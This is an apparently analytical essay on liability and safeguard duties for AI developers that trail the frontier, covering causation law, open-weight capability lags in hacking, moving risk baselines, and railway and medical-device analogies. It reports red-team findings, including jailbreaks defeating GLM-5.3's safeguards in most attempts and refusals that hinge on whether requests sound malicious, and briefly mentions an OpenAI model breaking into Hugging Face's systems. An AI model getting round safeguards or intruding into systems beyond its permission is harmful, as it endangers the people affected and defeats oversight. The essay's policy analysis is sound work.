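The current Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, makes an exception for such cases. If each of several acts would have caused the harm at the same time on its own, each counts as a cause. In a comment quoted in *Doull v. Foster*, the Restatement says that a wrongdoer "should not escape liability merely because of the fortuity of another sufficient cause". This is close to Parfit's first answer, though courts reached it earlier and with less argument. The Massachusetts court called such cases exceedingly rare.

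In asbestos cases, a worker may have breathed in asbestos at several workplaces, and it may be impossible to prove which exposures were necessary to make him ill. Massachusetts courts let a victim recover damages if a defendant's asbestos was a "substantial contributing factor" in the illness. In *Doull v. Foster*, the court abolished that test for ordinary negligence but left it in place for asbestos and other toxic substances, without committing to keep it.

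Williams and colleagues use a version of the asbestos problem as an analogy for AI. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines over his career, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that he would have become ill without its mine. No single mine was enough to cause the cancer either, so the rule about the two fires doesn't fit neatly. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* describes a broader test that fits better. Someone counts as a cause if their negligence was a necessary part of some group of negligent acts that together were enough to cause the injury. Any two of the mines form such a group, since neither would have been enough alone, so all five companies are causes.

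Courts become less comfortable with this reasoning as the number of wrongdoers grows. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned a man convicted of possessing images of a girl's sexual abuse, which thousands of other people had also possessed. She sought nearly $3.4 million in restitution from him, but it was impossible to show that her losses would have been smaller without his offense. The Court called it "anomalous" to turn away a victim merely because no one of many wrongdoers caused the harm alone. But it also warned against treating each offender as the cause of everything she had suffered, and it set aside a lower court's decision that would have made him liable for all of it. The case was about criminal restitution, where the rules differ from those of tort.

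It can also matter whether the other cause was anyone's fault. When Kohn wrote, the American Law Institute was debating whether to bar victims from recovering damages if the other sufficient cause was innocent. She gives the example of a woman who catches COVID-19 at lunch with two infected colleagues, only one of whom knew of her own infection. Under the rule from the fire case, the woman's family could sue the colleague who knew. If an innocent second cause were a defence, that colleague might escape liability. The law is clearer when both causes are wrongful. According to Sebok's *Damages*, the Institute's later work on remedies makes both wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damage.

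OpenAI's clause allows a company to adjust its safeguards when a rival is careless, but in court that carelessness could leave both companies liable. The follower might do better to argue that the rival had acted reasonably.

### A follower that weakened its safeguards

In an accident case, a follower would probably gain little by pointing to its rivals' conduct. If its chatbot gives a user dangerous advice and the user is hurt by following it, the ordinary but-for test is whether the harm would have happened without the follower's carelessness. Equally bad advice that another company's chatbot gives to other people doesn't change the answer.

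Cyberattacks and other misuse are harder to classify. In the fire case, both fires reached the property, but an attacker who uses the follower's model when they could have used GLM-5.3 has used only one of the two. The Restatement's exception covers causes that would have done the harm at the same time, so a court would have to decide whether an unused alternative counts. Barry and Øverland note that the law sometimes limits damages when one cause does the harm before another can. If the attacker combined both models in a single operation, the broader test from the mining example might fit better.

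Without an exception, victims would find it very hard to prove causation. In the earlier example, a follower's release raised expected attacks from 0.12 to 0.16 a year, so three quarters of the attacks would have happened anyway. A victim normally has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the release. No individual victim could show this without further evidence about the attacker, even though the release increased expected attacks by a third.

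A follower that weakens a safeguard is in a worse position than one that never had it. Williams and colleagues argue that the case for liability may be particularly strong here, because a company that recognised a risk and guarded against it can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. The public announcement that OpenAI promises to make before relying on its clause could become evidence against the company. But a victim would need evidence that the company caused the harm as well as foresaw it. The nurse in Massachusetts had been careless and still won. A rival's model helps the follower only on the question of causation.

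Williams and colleagues consider this a real risk for companies in principle but leave the full legal analysis to others. No court appears to have applied these doctrines to an AI developer that weakened a safeguard because a rival lacked one. A suitable case may take a long time to arise, because no developer is known to have announced such a change, and a victim would first have to find out which model the attacker used.

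## How fast do followers catch up, and with what safeguards?

A follower can't argue that attackers have an alternative until another developer has released the same capability, so the case for lighter duties depends on release dates. Researchers have often measured how long followers take to match leaders, but they have tested followers' safeguards much less often, even though those safeguards determine who can use a capability once it spreads.

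### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure a capability lag by counting the days from when a leader's model first scored at least as high as a follower's model to when the follower's model was released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release.

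By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without an open-weight model beating it. The lag at release is more useful in a debate about safeguards because it measures how long people could get the capability only from a closed model, while the later figure measures how dated the best open model has become.

Leaders improve in jumps, so a small gap in score can mean a long lag in time. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored 323, only 14 points below K3.1 Pro, but it was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December.

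Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but that only roughly separates followers from leaders. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, for example, sell access to closed models that trail the frontier.

### Three months, four or seven?

On Raschka's index, the lag of earlier open-weight models shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

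Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average for that year so far at four months. The increase may not be real, because the 90% confidence interval for the first estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag also varied a lot within the first period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B briefly closed the gap.

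In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 index points. According to a later Epoch analysis, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap takes nearly seven months to close. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference between four months and seven comes from the definition of "caught up". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations, so it could score somewhat lower and still count. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

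The remaining month probably comes from the jumps. Suppose a leader scores 150 in January and 160 in July, and a follower reaches 155 in September. Epoch's method gives a lag of two months, because no leader had passed 155 before July. A straight line between the leader's two scores passes 155 in April, which gives a lag of five months.

Defenders who want to be cautious should plan on having four months, because a follower may have caught up by then. A regulator deciding whether a follower has matched a leader needs the stricter test.

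Epoch's scores also change as it adds results. In the May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model at the time. By September Epoch had revised both scores, and the gap between them was 10.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the average rate.

### How far behind are closed followers?

Epoch's September 2026 data include closed models from many companies, so the same method gives a lag for each. These are the results for five recent models, two of them open-weight.

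| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | First model to score as high | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open) | 16 June | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 210 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, open) | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 133 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta, closed) | 5 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 181 days |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI, closed) | 12 August | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 188 days |
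| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google, closed) | 13 August | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 161 days |

Meta and xAI were both about six months behind the frontier, further than Moonshot, whose model was open-weight. A rule that treated every closed developer as a leader would therefore misclassify some large companies.

These lags are rough estimates. The 90% interval for Grok 4.6, 154.5 to 158.3 points, corresponds to a lag of five to eight months. Companies can catch up quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out less than two months earlier.

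When a closed follower catches up, it can keep safeguards on its model, so the capability doesn't necessarily reach criminals. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But OpenAI kept safeguards on the public version, so the skill was "already available" only in the weaker sense, and the defenders' head start over most criminals could continue.

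### How quickly do hacking skills spread?

Models with similar scores on a general index can differ widely in dangerous skills. The most detailed public evidence on hacking comes from AISI in Britain and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, that ranged from problems a technically minded non-expert could solve to ones that typically need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

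The other test used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack alone. Attacking the main network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released.

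AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall because it can't sustain a long project, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

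Followers' models may also add risk because they are cheaper, which a measure of capability lag doesn't capture. At advertised prices, a full attack run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was clearly weaker at attacking, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

Epoch's Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart summarise the result as a match with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about six weeks by then, so its lag at release would have been close to the five months that Fasano and colleagues describe between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

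#### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3 was one of the closest followers on general indexes, but it was weak at hacking when the American and British institutes tested it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that K3 achieved the most serious outcome on the exploit-building test ExploitBench, running any code on the target, in none of 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 also did far worse on the 32-step network.

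The weakness didn't last. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares K3's successor with the model that represented the closed frontier in June. The two performed about equally on three new networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, and AISI thinks the overall gap has "broadly held".

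K3 had failed different tests, so these don't show exactly how much Moonshot improved. Still, K3's poor results in the summer would have been bad evidence that Moonshot's next model could safely have weaker safeguards.

Z.ai also improved quickly. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. According to Axios, by mid-August Z.ai had GLM-5.3, which trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that benchmark among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai chose the models for that comparison, but Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites figures showing that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for Mythos Preview.

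### Are followers as close as they look?

Several of these measurements probably understate the gap between followers and the leader. Developers can tune their models for public benchmarks, and Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. For example, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

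Some of that difference may come from PortBench being harder. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. A follower's own test results are therefore weak evidence of whether it has matched a leader.

Old tests can also hide a gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models over several years, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems that was too easy to separate them. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

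#### Models that leaders keep back

Leaders don't always release their best models, and an index can include only models that somebody has tested. Epoch's list of record-setting models goes from GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April and leaves out Mythos Preview. If leaders are keeping stronger models private, the published lags understate how far behind followers are.

This makes little difference to misuse, because criminals can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. It matters more to defenders, who get extra time if the leader shares a powerful model with them before releasing it. The lag between public releases doesn't include that time.

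#### Do followers copy leaders?

A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. People disagree about how much followers depend on it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's uneven abilities. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, the model would have learned general skills but little about building exploits. AISI switched such filters off when it tested the American models, so it measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

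That would fit the results, but it is a guess about how Moonshot trained K3. The explanation fits GLM-5.3 less well, because Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public and Z.ai still nearly matched it within five months. Z.ai might have learned from GPT-5.5 or other public models, or developed the skills itself. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the researcher Nathan Lambert admits he has wondered how the Chinese companies "keep doing this".

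The value of a leader's safeguards depends partly on how much followers rely on copying the leader's models. If they rely on it heavily, filters that stop criminals from getting dangerous answers also keep those answers out of followers' training data. The filters would then delay followers too, and would delay them longest on the skills that leaders guard most closely. If followers can develop those skills independently, a leader can do little to slow them down.

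### What safeguards did the followers have?

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its capabilities. The model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that had a clearly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building an exploit without any stated bad purpose. Its refusals seem to have depended heavily on whether a request sounded malicious, which is a serious weakness because criminals and security researchers need much the same work done.

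GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI checked whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test is weak evidence of how much GLM-5.2 would help someone build a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better in other ways. It held up moderately well against publicly known methods of getting around its refusals, and it seemed harder than other open-weight models for an outsider to hijack while it was carrying out a user's task. A follower's safeguards can therefore be better than those of its closest competitors and still fall short of the leaders'.

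CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so these results don't cover any extra filters on Z.ai's hosted service. For downloaded copies, the results are close to the best case for safeguards, because users can remove the model's refusals altogether. AISI likewise found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, also examined GLM-5.2. CAISI still saw a substantial gap in capability, and its safety results were partly favourable. The Next Web's headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, is starker than CAISI's findings on both counts.

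#### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's handling of its next model, GLM-5.3, is the best example of a follower adopting safeguards. Axios reported that during the two-week delay before Z.ai published the model's weights, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. An observer they quote saw this as a sign that Chinese developers' risk management was becoming "more sophisticated".

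Z.ai also argued that releasing the weights was in the public interest. It said small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models.

The two-week delay was short, however, at about a tenth of the time Z.ai had taken to catch up with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the measures temporary guardrails and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The refusal training is the only one of Z.ai's protections that necessarily comes with a downloaded copy.

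In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks never succeeded against the protected Claude models. The comparison comes from a competitor, but AISI had also found that safeguards on earlier open-weight models presented little obstacle.

Z.ai's precautions show that a follower can accept the burden of delaying a release and testing a model with outsiders, but not that it can publish a model's weights and still keep the model well protected.

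### How long do a leader's safeguards protect people?

Suppose a law required the leader to put safeguards on a dangerous capability but exempted followers. The leader's safeguards would keep the capability from most criminals only until an exempt follower released it without safeguards. Events in 2026 suggest how long that might take.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could then use the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
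| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Trusted defenders |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which is nearly as good | OpenAI's customers, behind safeguards |
| June | Anthropic introduces the stronger Mythos 5 | Vetted users |
| Mid-August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, close to Mythos Preview | Selected security partners |
| End of August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone with enough computing power |
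| 4 November | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, comparable to Mythos 5 | Anyone with enough computing power |

In both cases, a model with a skill that Anthropic had restricted was free to download about five months later. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

Many attackers can't run a very large model, so they have to wait for a smaller one with the same capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, people with ordinary hardware get the capability some months after well-equipped groups do.

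Five months may not be enough time to secure even software. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get it onto people's computers, and attackers can study a published fix before it reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser during that delay, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's partners found 10,000 vulnerabilities, but this gives users limited protection until they install the fixes.

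#### Full duties, or time to prepare?

People draw opposite conclusions from this timeline. Supporters of full duties for followers think an exemption would waste much of the leader's effort, because the first release without safeguards ends the protection for everybody. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

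Others think capabilities will spread whatever any one company does, so leaders' safeguards can only delay this. They think governments and companies should use the delay to strengthen defences and let defenders use capable open models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. Papadatos thinks Delangue's claim is overstated.

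Some weak evidence supports the more relaxed view. Blanco reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October, over a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence is weak because a month is a short time to plan and carry out a major attack, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

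To see what the two sides disagree about, suppose defenders need nine months to prepare for a new capability, one follower matches the leader after five months, and another does after seven.

| Who protects the capability | First unprotected release | Months in which attackers have it before defenders are ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Month 0 | 9 |
| Only the leader | Month 5 | 4 |
| The leader and the first follower | Month 7 | 2 |
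| Everybody | None | 0 |

Supporters of full duties want the outcome in the last row. Their opponents expect some developer will always refuse those duties, perhaps because it is in a country with different rules, so they think the third row is the best achievable outcome.

Even in the third row, the first follower's safeguards halve the time defenders are exposed. The claim that safeguards only delay attackers is therefore a poor reason to exempt this follower, whose safeguards also delay them. It is a better reason to exempt the second follower if the first has already published an unprotected model, because the second's safeguards would then add little delay, at least for attackers who can use the first follower's model.

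The safeguards have drawbacks too. An open-weight developer in the first follower's position might have to withhold its weights for those two months, and defenders who can't get access to the leader's model would have to wait. A small security team might reasonably object to the delay, though a hospital that is slow to update its computers might welcome it.

This reasoning fits hacking best, because software companies can fix the flaws that AI finds. AISI warns that the lags it reports apply only to cyber capabilities. The lag in biology could be quite different, and CAISI's biology tests measured GLM-5.2's willingness to answer rather than its skill. Defences against a biological weapon, such as new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders, would be hard to put in place within five months. If a follower's model could give novices real help with such a weapon, a short head start would do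 little to make releasing the model safe.

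## What happens to total risk when the comparison point keeps moving?

Once a follower publishes an unprotected model, the next developer can compare its own model with that one, and later developers can compare theirs with both. Total risk can rise a long way even if every comparison is accurate, because each release changes the baseline for the next.

### Opposite verdicts on the same model

The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that a moving baseline may lead to "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal.

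Suppose researchers measure how many novices can complete a difficult laboratory task that matters for making a biological weapon. A policy requires strong safeguards for any model that raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. With the tools of 2021, 5% of novices succeed. Four developers then release slightly better open-weight models one after another, and a fifth, E, releases one that only matches D's. (All the figures are invented.)

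| Model | Novices who succeed | Rise over the tools of 2021 | Rise over the best earlier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 13% | 8 points | 8 points |
| B | 21% | 16 points | 8 points |
| C | 29% | 24 points | 8 points |
| D | 37% | 32 points | 8 points |
| E | 37% | 32 points | 0 points |

Every model from B onwards needs strong safeguards under the fixed baseline, but none of them does under the moving baseline, even though novices are now seven times as likely to succeed as they were in 2021.

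E, the follower, fails under the fixed baseline and passes under the moving one. Both of E's figures are correct. Its model is far more dangerous than anything people had in 2021, and publishing it changes little now that D's model is out. But E didn't cause the gradual rise in risk. The earlier developers did, by each going slightly beyond the last, and they all passed under the moving baseline. So the danger of a moving baseline comes mainly from models that are almost the same as earlier ones. In practice, many followers' models fit that description better than they fit an exact match.

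A fixed baseline has its own problems. The Forum points out that it could hold back careful companies while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became so much easier to use that 15% of novices could do the task without AI, a comparison with 2021 would wrongly attribute 10 points to E's model. Updating the baseline for everything except AI is one way to avoid this.

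OpenAI's "net new" test comes close to that. OpenAI uses it to decide which areas of capability, such as biology or cybersecurity, to track. An area qualifies only if people can't cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools "(e.g., available as of 2021)". The 2021 date is only an example, but the test always excludes frontier AI, so a rival's release can't take biology off OpenAI's list.

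The thresholds for individual models vary more in their comparison points. OpenAI measures biological risk against the fixed 2021 baseline, and AI that speeds up AI research against the productivity of its own researchers in 2024. For cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but OpenAI gives no date for "existing". A developer reading that wording in its own favor could argue in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had already removed the bottlenecks. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Its lowest tier for cyber risk covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources", but it doesn't specify whether those resources include downloadable models.

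Even the phrase "net new" has meant different things. OpenAI says Meta's 2025 framework partly inspired its criteria, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta at the time counted other frontier models among the existing tools. E's model would therefore have counted as net new under OpenAI's criteria but not under Meta's.

OpenAI therefore uses a mostly fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a partly moving one to decide how much protection it needs. Anthropic did much the same in 2025, with 2023 technology as the baseline for the first decision. Under such a policy, E's model could count as High and still qualify for lighter protection.

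### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 2% to total risk at the time. If total risk starts at 100, the first release can raise it to 102, the second can add 2% of 102, and so on. Even if every release follows the rule, total risk could reach 100 × 1.02³⁰ ≈ 181 after 30 releases and more than seven times its original level after 100.

This is the "exponential growth in risk" that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts if developers use existing models as the baseline. It objects in particular to developers who justify each new open-weight model by comparing it with their last one. Williams and colleagues call the same process a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that total risk could rise undetected across the industry. Each company would have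 accurate assessments showing small increases, but no one would be responsible for calculating the combined increase.

Part of the problem is that the rule sets its limit as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the first release may add 2 units of risk and the thirtieth may add almost 3.6, so the rule allows larger increases as total risk grows. If it allowed 2 units every time, 30 releases would add 60% instead of 81%, but total risk would still have no ceiling.

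A limit on each release also rewards developers for releasing smaller updates. A model that adds 10% would fail the test. If its developer instead released five versions over the year, each adding just under 2%, all five would pass and total risk would rise by about as much. This could happen without any intent to evade the limit, because companies already release frequent updates for commercial reasons.

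Limiting how much risk each developer may add per month would fix this for a single developer, but not for an industry. If one developer adds 1% a month, total risk rises by about 13% in a year. If ten developers each add 1% a month, it more than triples (1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3). Ten developers raise the risk about ten times as fast as one at first, and compounding then widens the gap. To control the total, somebody would have to set a combined limit and divide it among the developers, and each share would shrink whenever a new developer arrived.

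These calculations assume that companies measure the increases correctly. If a company thinks each release adds 2% when it really adds 3%, 30 releases raise total risk by 143%. Real assessments are uncertain by much more than one percentage point. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, for example, compared a worst-case version of the model with rival models whose dangerous capabilities OpenAI hadn't tried as hard to draw out.

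They also assume that nothing else changes, but a defender of moving baselines can fairly reply that society adapts. If better software, vaccines and policing cut total risk by 2% between one release and the next, they almost cancel the 2% that each release adds, and risk after 30 releases is about where it started. That could happen in cybersecurity, where the same models help defenders. But a developer that uses a moving baseline never has to check whether it has happened, and the test would allow the next 2% increase even if the defences had failed.

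If an exact follower's model gives attackers nothing new, it adds 0% to the risk of misuse, and 30 such releases also add 0%. Real followers' models differ slightly from what came before, for example by being cheaper, easier to run or better at one step of an attack, and the 2% represents the risk from these differences. Even an exact follower's model can still add to the risk of accidents.

### How one careless rival can lower everyone's safeguards

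Standards can also fall all at once. Suppose a leader's filters block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival with a similar model blocks 60%. If a rule requires only that the leader stay "more protective" than its rival, the leader can cut its rate to 61% and still comply. The share of dangerous requests that get through the leader's filters then rises from 5% to 39%, nearly eight times the original share.

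OpenAI's clause, which uses that phrase, also forbids any adjustment that meaningfully increases overall risk. This second condition would have to provide nearly all the constraint here, because the first allows almost the whole drop. Whether overall risk rises depends on what people do when the leader refuses their requests.

| After the leader refuses | Requests that succeed somewhere, with the leader at 95% | With the leader at 61% |
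| --- | --- | --- |
| People give up | 5% | 39% |
| They try the rival, and the two filters fail independently | 43% | 63% |
| They try the rival, and its filter blocks only requests the leader would block even at 61% | 40% | 40% |

In the second row, the rival lets through 40% of the requests that the leader refused. When the leader blocks 95%, the total share that gets through is 5% + 0.4 × 95% = 43%. When it blocks 61%, the total is 39% + 0.4 × 61%, or about 63%. So the leader's safeguards prevent a good deal of harm even if every attacker also tries the rival, because many would have to get past two different filters.

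Only the last row supports the claim that the leader can relax without adding risk. It requires everyone to switch and the rival to let through the very requests the leader would stop blocking. A rival with no working safeguards automatically meets the second requirement, so an unprotected open-weight model makes a much stronger case for relaxing than a closed model with mediocre filters.

If users can strip every refusal from a rival's downloadable model, a company that blocks just 1% of dangerous requests is already "more protective" than that rival, so the condition requires very little. Williams and colleagues worry about this kind of race to the bottom, in which a single defector prompts many companies to lower their safeguards.

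The drop might happen even without a defector. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that companies will include the systems they expect from competitors in the comparison point, so that each behaves recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Suppose two companies both block 95%. Each hears a rumour that the other will soon fall to 60%, and each cuts its own safeguards to 61% in advance. Both would then feel vindicated. Anthropic's 2024 clause was open to this problem because it applied when a rival was merely on track to cross a threshold.

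#### Would companies really cut their safeguards?

A rule that permits 61% doesn't require any company to drop to that level. Companies may stay above it because a reputation for safety has commercial value and because they could be sued. Williams and colleagues suggest that careful companies may also be readier for future regulation and have more influence over it. A good record also helps if something goes wrong, and weakening a safeguard could damage public trust.

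OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 gives this reply some support. It was then requiring much more monitoring of its most capable models during training and testing, which it estimated took roughly 20% of the computing power used for the work being monitored. It also reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems. No rival's behaviour required any of this. But most of these measures, which followed the Hugging Face breach, protect against OpenAI's own models acting badly, not against customers misusing them, and a company has an obvious interest in preventing accidents that will be publicly linked to it.

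The incentives are weaker when nobody can trace the harm. If the police never learn which chatbot a criminal used to plan an attack, its developer loses no customers. Reputation is also partly relative, so a company that blocks 61% can still advertise itself as safer than a rival that blocks 60%. Williams and colleagues observe that a gradual decline is less likely than a sudden one to cause an immediate backlash. I expect these incentives to prevent a collapse at well-known companies more reliably than they prevent a gradual decline, or any decline at little-known companies.

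### A comparison that holds the standard up

Comparing a new product with existing ones doesn't always weaken safety. French railways, for example, use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). Under the definition that Williams and colleagues quote, a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art".

"Globally" means overall. A new metro line is allowed a slightly higher risk of one kind of accident, such as falls on the platform, if it reduces other risks by at least as much. The operator has to show that passengers will be no worse off than on a comparable line. It doesn't have to calculate how much safety is worth, which the British test of reasonable practicability would require.

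Suppose the best comparable line has two deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. A new line must do no worse. If it has 1.5, the next line must do no worse than 1.5. The baseline moves here too, but only towards safety, because every improvement becomes part of the state of the art and a bad line elsewhere doesn't lower the standard.

GAMAB would give the opposite result from the "more protective" rule for the two AI companies above. The company that blocks 60% would have to reach 95%, and the one that blocks 95% would have to stay there. A later, more capable model would need even better safeguards to be no more dangerous overall.

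The railway analogy has limits. Engineers can use decades of accident records to estimate how safe the reference line is, but nobody has comparable figures for AI-enabled catastrophes. Regulators also accepted the existing lines as safe enough before anyone used them as a reference, and no one has done that for AI models in general. GAMAB keeps each system as safe as its predecessors but doesn't limit total risk. Ten equally safe lines with equal traffic cause about ten times as many deaths as one. That is usually acceptable for railways because the extra lines carry extra passengers, but it would be harder to accept for models that each have a small chance of causing a global disaster.

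### Fifty years of "substantially equivalent" medical devices

American medical device law uses a comparison that works more like the AI companies' clauses. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, must get premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. Makers of most other devices that need review can use the lighter 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. They must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.

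The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older device. Some of these chains go back to products that were on sale before the law took effect in 1976 and that the FDA had never systematically reviewed for safety.

#### What the recalls show

In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) checked how each device in the FDA's most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Of the 113 recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Most of the others had been exempt from review.

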